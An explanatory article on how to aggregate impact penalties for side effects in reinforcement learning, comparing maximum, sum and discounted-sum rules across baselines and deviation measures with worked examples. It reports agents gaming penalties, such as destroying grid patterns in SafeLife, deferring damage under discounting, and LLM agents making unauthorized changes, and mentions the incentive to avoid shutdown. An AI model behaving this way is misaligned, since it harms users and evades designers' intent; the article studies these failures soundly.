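# Maximum, sum or discounted sum: how to add up penalties for an agent's side effects

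## What an impact penalty is and where the adding up happens

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not call for. An agent can cause many such changes in one run, to different objects and at different times, so the designer needs a rule that combines them into a single number. The rule can keep only the largest change, add the changes up, or add them up with less weight on the later ones. The choice of rule affects which behaviour earns the most reward.

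*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the reward depends only on where the box ends up, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can penalize breaking the vase, but cannot add a penalty for every socket the robot might short out and every wall it might damage. The paper therefore suggests penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget for such change.

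Agents built on language models now cause side effects in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs by eleven models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The model made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. In one such change, a model cancels a whole series of meetings when the user asked about only one of them. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because the models often guessed where they should have asked. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized change. A run counts once in these percentages whether it contains one such change or ten, which is a rather coarse way of combining side effects.

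### Reward, penalty and weight

Most work on impact penalties uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step t, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a state s_t (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a numerical reward r_t. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from the starting state s_0 until the task ends or time runs out. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted total r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts about 90% as much as an immediate one.

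Not every irreversible change is a side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast two tasks. In one, the agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict prohibition on irreversible change would save the vase and forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted one. A penalty allows a trade instead. At each step the agent receives

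r_t − λ · d(s_t; b_t)

where b_t is the baseline, the state with which the actual state is compared; d is the deviation, the measured distance between the two; and λ ≥ 0 is the weight of the penalty. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for this weight.) Walking through the vase saves a step or two, so a moderate penalty outweighs the gain. The omelette carries a large reward, so the same penalty does not outweigh it.

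The weight on the penalty, λ, sets the trade-off between task reward and impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that λ often has to convert units as well, since the task reward and the deviation need not share a scale. They also connect it to constrained optimization, where λ is the weight that gives the penalized problem the same solution as one with a fixed limit on impact. The usual way to find a value is to start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail, because the useful range may be so narrow that a single step down takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ during use. After each action they add η(ℓ − α) to it, where ℓ is the observed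 loss between 0 and 1, α is the loss rate the user will tolerate, and η is a step size. This raises λ after failures and lowers it after safe actions.

The task reward in the formula also gives the agent a reason to act. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty of −λ for each forbidden action, such as a destructive shell command. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, with task success about equal, though very low in both cases. When they removed the outcome reward and kept the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, since the easiest way to avoid every forbidden action is to do nothing. A program applies their penalty by checking each action against a list of rules, without using a baseline. This works where somebody can write the list, which the vase problem puts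 in doubt.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, b_t = s_0. It penalizes the agent for everything that has changed since the episode began, including changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer return to the starting state, so an agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

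The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It sets b_t to the state the world would have reached at time t if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for the empty plate. The remaining problem is offsetting, in which an agent undoes even the wanted result of its task to get back to the baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* to deal with this. At each step, the baseline b_t is the state that would have followed had the agent behaved as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing once, so only the latest action can cause a deviation. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it finally falls off, the fall is already part of the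 baseline. An inaction rollout addresses this by using a model of the environment to run both branches, with and without the latest action, forward with the agent idle. The penalty then compares what happens in them. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at one fixed later step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ on the comparison k steps ahead, so measuring the effect of a single action already involves a discounted sum.

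Neither inaction baseline is always a sensible standard of comparison. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and an agent whose effects are compared with those of a crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Measures of deviation

A natural measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

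R(x; y) = max over policies π of the expected value of γ_r^N

where N is the number of steps that π needs to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount that belongs to the measure and need not equal the task discount γ. The unreachability measure is then 1 − R(s_t; b_t). With γ_r = 1 it registers only changes that the agent might be unable to reverse. With γ_r below 1 it also registers reversible changes, because the way back takes time. Its defect is that it tops out. As soon as there is no way back it equals 1, for one broken vase or for a hundred.

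Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in its place, asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. It averages the loss of reachability over all states s in the state space S:

d(s_t; b_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The paper's example is a world with two vases and therefore four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable from the untouched state. Breaking the first vase makes two of them unreachable, so with γ_r = 1 the deviation from the untouched state is 2/4 = 1/2. (With γ_r below 1 it is (1 + γ_r)/4, which approaches 1/2 as γ_r approaches 1.) Breaking both vases gives 3/4 with γ_r = 1. The measure therefore grows with the damage, but the second vase adds only half as much as the first. Unreachability gives 1 in both cases.

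Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer picks n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and V_i(s) stands for the most discounted reward of type i that an agent could collect starting from s. The measure is the average of |V_i(b_t) − V_i(s_t)| over the n functions. Both this and relative reachability fit what Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s_t; b_t) = Σ_i w_i · f(V_i(b_t) − V_i(s_t))

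For relative reachability, V_i is the reachability of state i, the weight w_i is 1/|S|, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For attainable utility, w_i is 1/n and f is the absolute value, so gains are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to achieve almost anything, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize that.

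A third choice of f is to leave the difference as it is, so that gains cancel losses. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives this version from a formal game. The agent acts on the average of many possible reward functions, and at each step a human reveals the true one with probability p. The best policy maximizes the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the expected loss of attainable value relative to the inaction baseline, with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. The weight λ therefore depends on how likely the human is to reveal the true reward function at each step, and a probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 1/9. When the differences keep their signs, the baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The baseline matters in the other two measures because truncation and absolute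 value treat gains and losses unequally.

### The rules and the places where they apply

Given non-negative deviations x_1, …, x_n, the basic aggregation rules are:

- maximum (the max-norm, or worst-case rule): max(x_1, …, x_n)
- sum: x_1 + … + x_n
- mean: (x_1 + … + x_n)/n
- discounted sum, for deviations in order of time: x_0 + γx_1 + γ²x_2 + …

Another rule is the discounted maximum, max(x_0, γx_1, γ²x_2, …). *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines these rules for rewards and gives a small example in which the sum, the mean and the maximum of the same rewards favour different policies. An agent does best by making the aggregate large for rewards and small for deviations.

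A designer can apply such a rule across variables, as Σ_i does in the value-difference formula. The published measures use a sum or a mean here. With a fixed number n of auxiliary functions, taking the mean instead of the sum has the same effect as dividing λ by n. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues divide a plain sum by the total value attainable across the same functions if the agent does nothing, so duplicating the whole set does not change the penalty. This scaling also makes λ the penalty for losing all attainable value. In most of their test environments, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces all attainable value to zero, so with λ above 1 the agent never finishes. Overman and Bayati add up the distances between several overseers' scores for a proposed action and for a cautious default. The overseers can be smaller language models or simple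 heuristics.

Across time, the discounted sum comes in without anyone having to choose it. A penalty inside the reward passes through the return along with everything else:

Σ_t γᵗ(r_t − λd_t) = Σ_t γᵗr_t − λ · Σ_t γᵗd_t

where d_t is short for d(s_t; b_t). A designer who wants the plain total or the worst moment has to change the learning problem to get it. The return is not the only place where time enters, either. An attainable-utility penalty with rollouts can discount three times: by γ_r inside each V_i, by γ along the rollout, and by γ again in the return. Many papers set γ_r equal to γ, which hides the fact that they do different jobs. Overman and Bayati's method, by contrast, has no sum over time in its penalty. It scores each action by itself, and the past matters only through the current value of λ.

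Finally, reinforcement learning averages over random outcomes. A sum is the same whether the averaging comes before or after the adding, but the order matters for a maximum. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a deviation of 1 occurs at the first step or the second. The largest deviation is 1 in every episode, so its expected value is 1. But the expected deviation at each step is 1/2, so the maximum of the expected deviations is 1/2. Tang and colleagues note that an early method for maximizing peak reward mistakenly swapped the order of averaging and taking the maximum, and so optimized the wrong quantity.

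Chance affects the baseline too, and papers disagree about how to account for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere with the person in those cases, and not to break the vase in the others, so they would compare each run with what would have happened in the same run with the same accidents. They concede that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues, taking up an older proposal, prefer to compare probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, because in a chaotic environment any single alternative history will differ greatly from the actual one. But an agent that stopped the person every time and broke the vase itself in 10% of runs would exactly match the averaged baseline for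 the vase.

### Levels and changes

The choice of baseline also determines how often the agent is penalized for the same side effect. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, a vase that the agent broke at step 5 still counts as a deviation at every later step until the episode ends, so the penalty is on levels. The stepwise baseline gives a penalty on changes. The agent is penalized for the vase only at step 5, because after that the vase is broken in both states being compared. Li and Shi's penalty on each forbidden action works the same way.

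In the two-vase world, the effect of the aggregation rule depends on whether the penalty is on levels or on changes. Suppose the agent breaks one vase at step 5 of a 20-step episode and the other at step 10, with no discounting. A penalty on levels is 1/2 at each of steps 5 to 9 and 3/4 at each of steps 10 to 20, which adds up to 10.75. A penalty on changes is 1/2 at step 5 and 1/4 at step 10, which adds up to 3/4, the same as the final level. Under the maximum, the penalty on levels is 3/4 and the penalty on changes is 1/2. Breaking the second vase doesn't increase the maximum for the penalty on changes, because it is a smaller change than breaking the first.

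A designer can shrink the gap between the two totals without changing the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for staying able to do future tasks instead of penalizing it for losing that ability. They run the inaction baseline from the start of the episode and so work with levels. They multiply the amount at each step before the last by 1 − γ and the amount at the final step by 1. After discounting, these weights add up to 1 over an episode of any length, so a long episode does not inflate the total merely by having more steps at which to count the same vase.

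## Four plans scored under each rule

Suppose a robot has six steps in which to clear a storeroom, and the only things it can damage are identical cups. It has four plans, all of which finish the job and earn the same task reward. They differ in how many cups the robot breaks, and when:

| Plan | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Cups broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
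| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each broken cup counts as a deviation of 1. The example is an illustration, and the scores below come from arithmetic, not from a trained agent.

### Penalty on changes

Here the robot receives one penalty for each cup. The table below shows the scores, with γ = 0.8 for the discounted sum and the lowest score in each column in bold.

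| Plan | Sum | Maximum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | **1** | 3.69 |
| C | 6 | 6 | **1.97** |
| D | **4** | 2 | 3.28 |

Under the sum, the robot does best with plan D, which breaks the fewest cups. The other three plans tie, so the sum gives the robot no reason to spread damage out, to concentrate it or to put it off.

Under the maximum, the agent does best with plan B, which spreads the damage most evenly. Plan B breaks two more cups than D, but never more than one at a time. It would still score 1 if it broke a cup at every step for a hundred steps. Plans A and C tie, because it makes no difference when the worst step happens. Plan B would also do best under a sum of squared deviations.

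Under the discounted sum, the robot does best with plan C, in which all the damage happens at the last possible moment. Damaging six cups at step 5 adds a penalty of 6 × 0.8⁵ = 1.97, less than a third of the penalty at step 0.

That last result, in which plan C beats plan D, holds only if 6γ⁵ is less than 2 + 2γ², which requires γ below about 0.905. Published experiments tend to use higher values. Turner and colleagues set γ to 0.996 by default, and Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, settled on 0.97. At 0.97, C scores 5.15 and D scores 3.88, so D is still the better plan, as it is under the plain sum. The robot would have to put off breaking the six cups until step 15 to give C a lower penalty than D. At 0.996 it would have to wait until step 103, but the episodes in Turner and colleagues' experiments last at most 20 steps.

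The maximum and the sum also give different totals in records of real agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted 421 unauthorized changes across 337 runs of office tasks that had at least one. If every such change counts as 1, taking the maximum within each run gives a total of 337, and taking the sum gives 421. These totals are fairly close because at least three quarters of the affected runs must have contained exactly one change. The choice of rule still affects how much of the damage appears to be visible to people outside the workspace. Such changes occurred in half of the affected runs (169 of 337) but made up 40% of the unauthorized changes (170 of 421).

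### Penalty on levels

Now let the robot pay for the level of damage at every step, and assume that broken cups stay broken. Plan A has six broken cups throughout, so its levels are 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. Plan B's are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, plan C's are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and plan D's are 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4. The same three rules give:

| Plan | Sum | Maximum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 6 | 22.14 |
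| B | 21 | 6 | 10.58 |
| C | **6** | 6 | **1.97** |
| D | 20 | **4** | 11.16 |

The sum now favours plan C, although nothing is discounted. A cup broken at step 0 counts six times before the episode ends, and a cup broken at step 5 counts once. If x_t is the number of cups the robot breaks at step t, the sum of the levels is

6x_0 + 5x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5

so each step of delay makes a cup cheaper by 1. The discounted sum adds a second reason to wait. It also reverses the order of B and D, because D does more of its damage early.

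Plan C has the lower total penalty because the episode ends right after the damage. Each further step the robot stood idle would add 6 to C's total and 4 to D's. After seven steps they would tie at 48, and after eight D's total would be lower, at 52 against C's 54.

Under the maximum, the best plan is now D instead of B. Breaking one cup at a time no longer lowers the score, because the broken cups accumulate and the level at step 5 is 6 either way. The scores in this column match those for the sum of changes in the first table because, when nothing is repaired, the highest level is the last one, which equals the total of all the changes.

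The robot's choice therefore depends on both the rule and whether the penalty is on changes or levels. A designer who wants it to break as few cups as possible can use the sum with a penalty on changes or the maximum with a penalty on levels. With the penalties swapped, the robot chooses plan C or plan B, and both break six cups.

The two columns no longer match when the robot repairs damage. Suppose it follows plan A and then mends all six cups at step 3. The levels become 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, with a sum of 18 and a maximum of 6. A penalty on changes stays at 6 if it counts only losses, because mending the cups doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If it also counts gains, the mending adds another 6. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise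 baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door.

One remedy is to give the penalty back when the agent undoes a change. SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's test environment, is a grid of cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. In one of their training set-ups, the agent loses λ when a cell changes from its starting value and regains λ if it resets the cell. This penalizes changes but keeps the starting state as the baseline, which would ordinarily lead to a penalty on levels. Without discounting, the net penalty is the number of cells that differ at the end, so the version of plan A in which the agent undoes its changes would score 0. With γ = 0.8 it would score 6 − 6 × 0.8³ = 2.93, because the agent gets the penalty back three steps later, when it counts for less.

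*All's Well That Ends Well* uses a distance between states to define an auxiliary reward, and proves that the size of the resulting penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. If that impact is the number of cups still broken at the end, the four original plans score 6, 6, 6 and 4, and the mended plan scores 0.

### What the example assumes

The tables rest on three simplifications: the plans earn equal task rewards, their outcomes are certain, and all deviations are in the same unit.

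The assumption that fails most often is probably that the plans have equal rewards. If a harmless plan always brought as much reward as a harmful one, even the smallest penalty would decide the choice, and λ would hardly matter. Experimenters sometimes arrange this on purpose. In the sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent reaches its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In their box environment, however, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. The safe route is longer and so brings less reward, because the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for arriving.

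In other experiments, safety measures reduced task performance more. Wainwright and Eckersley found that a penalty during training almost always lowered task performance, and that with large penalties their agents drifted towards doing nothing. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling language-model agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered their task completion by 13–17 percentage points.

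A small change to the storeroom shows what unequal rewards do. Let plan A be a shortcut that earns 10 in total, let the other plans earn 7, and let the robot also have the option of standing idle, with no reward and no penalty. With a penalty on changes, the results are:

- Under the sum, the robot chooses plan D only if λ is between 1.5 and 1.75.
- Under the maximum, it chooses plan B if λ is between 0.6 and 7.
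- Under the discounted sum, it chooses plan C if λ is between about 0.74 and 3.56.

If λ is below a rule's range, the robot takes the shortcut, and if λ is above it, the robot stands idle. The range for the sum is so narrow that a designer who lowers λ from 2 to 1 in a single step will miss it, a danger Lindner and colleagues warn of. The other two rules are much easier to tune, but under them the robot gives up 3 points of reward and still breaks six cups.

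*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggests a partial safeguard against such trades. It caps the task reward at a level the agent can get close to fairly easily and leaves the penalty unbounded, so the penalty for a large enough impact exceeds any reward the task could give. This penalty is also a maximum, but it is taken over descriptions of the world rather than time steps. It is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any one description.

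Whether outcomes are certain matters most under the maximum. Suppose that at each step of plan B the robot has a one-in-six chance of breaking six cups, independently of the other steps, instead of breaking one cup for sure. The expected damage at each step is still 1, so the expected sum and expected discounted sum do not change. But the chance of at least one accident in six steps is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%, so the expected maximum rises from 1 to 3.99. Plan D, which scores 2, is now the better choice under the maximum. Chance also makes a maximum harder to optimize, because the agent needs to know what has already happened in the episode. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this in a two-step problem with random outcomes, where the goal is to maximize the smallest reward.

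Randomness can also spoil the penalty itself. Some SafeLife levels contain cells that keep producing new life at random. In these levels, the penalty for departing from the starting state grew large early in each episode, and its apparent randomness overwhelmed the task reward. The agents also learned to destroy newly grown patterns, which brought the grid closer to its starting state.

Cups can all be counted equally, but most environments contain more than one kind of object, so the designer has to choose how much each kind counts. If the four objects in plan D were plates, and the designer counted a plate as two cups, D's sum on changes would be 8 and D would go from the best plan to the worst. The designer's description of the state can have a similar effect. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may be described as a constant part of the environment or as a constantly changing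 one. A fan that the robot has switched on could therefore appear in the first table as a single change, like plan A, or as a change at every step, like plan B.

The units of attainable-utility penalties are arbitrary. Multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten does not change its best policy, but it makes every difference in attainable value ten times as large. Turner and colleagues scale their penalty for this reason, which Overman and Bayati also explain. The scaling does not stop one function with unusually large values from dominating the sum. This problem is limited in Turner and colleagues' experiments because every auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1.

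Deviations of the same size can differ in how bad they are, even when they are measured in the same unit. Lindner and colleagues compare an agent whose movements slightly alter the weather with one that causes a hurricane. Both effects can arise from the same chaotic dynamics, but people mind only the hurricane. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a change was authorized and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much harm it did, so a stray comment on a ticket and an email to the wrong customer count equally toward its total of 421.

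Scoring plans by hand can lead to mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan told Victoria Krakovna that he had worked out what relative reachability would do in one test case and later realized he was "totally wrong" because he had missed part of the definition. Krakovna and her colleagues also wrongly expected that, in the sushi environment, an agent penalized for making the starting state unreachable would take the dish off the belt. The agent left it there because it can never return to the starting state in that small grid, so every plan gets the same penalty.

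## Combining many variables: the largest change, the total or the average

One action can change many different kinds of things, and the designer has to combine those changes into one penalty before adding up penalties over time. The choice between the largest change, the total and the average matters most when an agent can do its job by making either one serious change or many minor ones.

### The largest gap in probability

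Armstrong and Levinstein use the largest change in any variable. Their penalty starts from a list of deliberately unrelated variables that describe the world coarsely, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of such variables, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, or even define them very exactly, because they only sort possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every variable has the same value in both.

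Let X be the event that the AI comes on and ¬X the event that it stays off. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The formula compares probabilities because any action alters the details of the future. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, so Alice's chance of winning is about the same whether the AI is on or off.

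The maximum is taken over cells, which are complete combinations of values, rather than over individual variables. This weakens the penalty a great deal. Suppose there are eleven yes-or-no variables. Ten behave like independent, fair coin tosses, and the AI has no effect on them. The eleventh is whether anyone lives in Dhaka, which is always true with the AI off and never true with it on. The variables make 2,048 cells. With the AI off, half the cells have a probability of 1/1,024 each and the rest have a probability of zero. With the AI on, the two halves swap probabilities. No outcome is possible in both cases, yet the gap in every cell is only 1/1,024, so R is about 0.001. Adding up the gaps instead gives 2, the highest possible total for two probability distributions.

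Each further coin-toss variable halves R, and with thirty of them it is below one in a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the reverse, arguing that extra variables make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that escapes the penalty, because the plan has to meet all the constraints at once. That reasoning fits a maximum over variables, which treats each variable's probabilities as a separate constraint. In the Dhaka example, such a maximum would be 1. The maximum over cells works best against an AI that forces the world into one particular state, because the probability of that cell then rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

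A maximum over variables also misses some changes, because it ignores the relationships between variables. Suppose a hospital's mains supply and its generator each fail on 10% of days, independently, so both are down on 1% of days. If an AI made them always fail together, both would be down on 10% of days, without any change in either one's failure rate. The maximum over variables would be 0, and the maximum over cells would be 0.09.

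Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a version that asks how much the AI matters to anything people might value:

R = max over u′ in U and S ⊂ F of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

U is a large set of utility functions, each of which scores how good a world is. F is a large set of other facts about the world, and S is any selection of those facts. They suggest that the AI, or another one, could pick a U that is likely to contain what humans really care about. In the Dhaka example, a function that scores 1 for an inhabited city and 0 for an empty one gives a penalty of 1, however many coin tosses the description includes.

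Suppose U contained every function with values between 0 and 1, and so covered everything anyone could care about, and S were empty. This maximum would then equal half the sum of the gaps over all cells. With a smaller U, the result depends on which functions the designer or the AI has put in, and on their scale. The formula has no scaling term, so a function that runs from 0 to 1,000 can outweigh all the others.

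The paper adds, in a single sentence, that "softer" versions of the maximum norm could work as well. It also warns that a series of AIs might have a large combined impact even if each one's impact is small. If a hundred AIs each shift a different variable by 0.05, none of them is penalized for more than 0.05. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do, and they call this a patch.

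### One grave change or a hundred slight ones

A simpler example, with deviations instead of probabilities, shows how the three rules differ. The agent can finish its task either by changing one of 100 variables by 1 or by changing all 100 by 0.05 each.

| Rule | One variable changed by 1 | 100 variables changed by 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1 | 5 |
| Mean over 100 variables | 0.01 | 0.05 |
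| Mean over 1,000 variables | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The agent makes the hundred slight changes if the penalty is the maximum, and the one grave change if it is the sum or the mean. In the last row, the designer adds 900 variables that neither plan touches, which leaves the maximum and the sum unchanged but reduces the mean to a tenth of its previous value.

This dilution doesn't change the ranking of the two plans, but it weakens the penalty relative to task reward. Suppose λ is 100 and a shortcut that changes one variable by 1 brings 0.5 in extra reward. With 100 variables, the penalty under the mean rule is 1, and the agent declines the shortcut. With 1,000 variables, the penalty is 0.1, and the agent takes it, even though only the description of the world has become more detailed. The designer can multiply λ by ten to compensate, but an agent that moves between a small room and a warehouse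 would need a different λ in each.

A related weakness of the sum is that it depends on how finely the designer describes each object. If ten variables describe a vase and one describes a lamp, and breaking an object changes each of its variables by 1, then the penalty is 10 for breaking the vase and 1 for breaking the lamp. Under the maximum, the penalty is 1 for either.

The maximum wrongly ignores every change except the largest. Once the agent has changed one variable by 1, it can change each of the other 99 by up to 1 without increasing the penalty. The first change may be one that the task requires. For example, if an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a broken vase counts no more than a broken egg, breaking a vase as well adds nothing to the penalty.

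Chance can also set the maximum. Suppose each variable has an independent 1% chance of deviating by 1 for reasons outside the agent's control. With 100 variables, at least one does so 63% of the time, and with 1,000, almost always. The agent's own changes then don't raise the penalty unless one is larger than 1. Under the sum, these chance deviations add a roughly constant amount, and each of the agent's own changes still adds to the penalty.

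With the sum, an agent may make one grave change to avoid many small ones. Suppose a robot must cross a room full of houseplants. It can either brush past a hundred of them, bending each a little, or cut down the one that blocks a clear path. With the numbers in the table, it cuts the plant down, and it would do so whenever this spared more than twenty others. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes the same fault in training that adds up several reward scores for a language model's answer. Many slightly positive scores can hide one that is critically low. The paper also notes that a plain sum rewards further gains on scores that are already good as much as gains on scores that are unacceptable.

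The robot has made the right choice if a bent plant is a twentieth as bad as a felled one. But the sum fails as a penalty when harm grows faster than the measured deviation, which seems likely for most breakable things.

### Scaling in the published measures

Turner and colleagues use a sum. Before scaling, their penalty is an L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in attainable value between acting and doing nothing across all the auxiliary reward functions. They count many functions because the designers may have given the agent the wrong goal. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if the auxiliary functions don't include it.

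Turner and colleagues divide the sum of differences by the total value attainable if the agent does nothing, which reintroduces dilution. An auxiliary function that an action doesn't affect adds nothing to the sum but still adds to the divisor. Nine hundred such functions would dilute the penalty much as they dilute a mean. In practice there may be few of them. Turner and colleagues suspect that the abilities to reach different goals are closely correlated, and in one gridworld five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect. Correlation also means that a single event changes many terms of an unscaled sum at once.

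They offer a second way to scale, which is to divide by the penalty for some mild action. Unlike dividing by the total, this gives the same result when a designer adds a constant to the auxiliary rewards. In an environment that never ends, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises every attainable value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default discount of 0.996. The differences between values stay the same, so the unscaled penalties do too, including the one for the mild action. But if the auxiliary rewards were between 0 and 1, no attainable value was above 250 before the change, so the total at least doubles, and dividing by it cuts the scaled penalty by at least half.

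Krakovna and colleagues take a mean, but it runs over states of the world, not over variables, and this makes it resistant to dilution. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states, and breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, whether n is two or a hundred. In general, breaking k vases gives a deviation of

1 − 2^(−k)

when there is no discounting inside the reachability measure. Untouched vases make no difference.

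A drawback of the same formula is that each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the tenth adds less than 0.001. A hundred broken vases give a penalty of almost exactly 1, only twice the penalty for one. After the first few vases, the agent has about as little reason to spare the next as it would if the penalty were the largest single change.

Some untouched variables do dilute the mean over states. If one vase was already broken when the agent started, the agent can never reach the half of the states in the description where that vase is whole, which halves every deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states much more than others. Weights could also remove the unreachable states.

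The average is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes an agent by the average of the negative changes an action causes across several value functions, measured against the stepwise inaction baseline.

### The worst case for other people

The measures so far compare what the agent itself could still do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look at what others could do afterwards. In their basic setting, the agent acts alone until it reaches a final state s′, and then others act in the world it has left. The agent has a set of possible value functions V for them, each with a probability P(V), where V(s′) is the reward that somebody can expect to collect from s′ onwards. At the end, the agent receives its own reward times a coefficient α₁, plus γα₂ times one of three quantities:

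- the expected value, Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- the worst case, the smallest V(s′) among all functions with a probability above zero
- the expected value without credit for improvements, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

These are amounts to maximize, so a minimum here does the work that a maximum does for deviations.

The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that plays with a doll and then leaves it for the others, who lose 1 point for every step they take. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, the agent leaves the doll near most of the others if it uses the expected value. If it uses the worst case, it places the doll to shorten the longest walk. Under the third rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

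The same pattern appears with five players at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 along a corridor and a doll that starts at 7. Putting the doll at 2 gives the shortest total walk, 12 steps, but the player at 10 then has to walk 8 of them. With the doll at 5, nobody walks more than 5 steps and the total is 19. Leaving the doll at 7 gives a total of 25, but moving it left would make the player at 10 walk farther.

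The doll example illustrates optimal behaviour. The paper's reported rewards for trained agents, in a gridworld where two agents share a key, come from versions that average or add up the others' rewards. As α₂ increases, the others do as well or better, and the acting agent does as well or worse. Alamdari and colleagues say they saw the same trend under their other formulations. This is stronger evidence for using the coefficient than for using the worst-case rule.

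One problem with the worst case is that it doesn't depend on how likely each value function is, as long as the probability is above zero, so a value function with a probability of 0.1% can determine what the agent does. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) finds the same contrast between the mean and the worst case in language model training, where several learned reward models may score the same answer differently. It derives the two as opposite limits of a single pessimistic rule. Using the mean amounts to assuming that the differences between the models don't matter, and using the worst case amounts to assuming the worst possible distribution of rewards.

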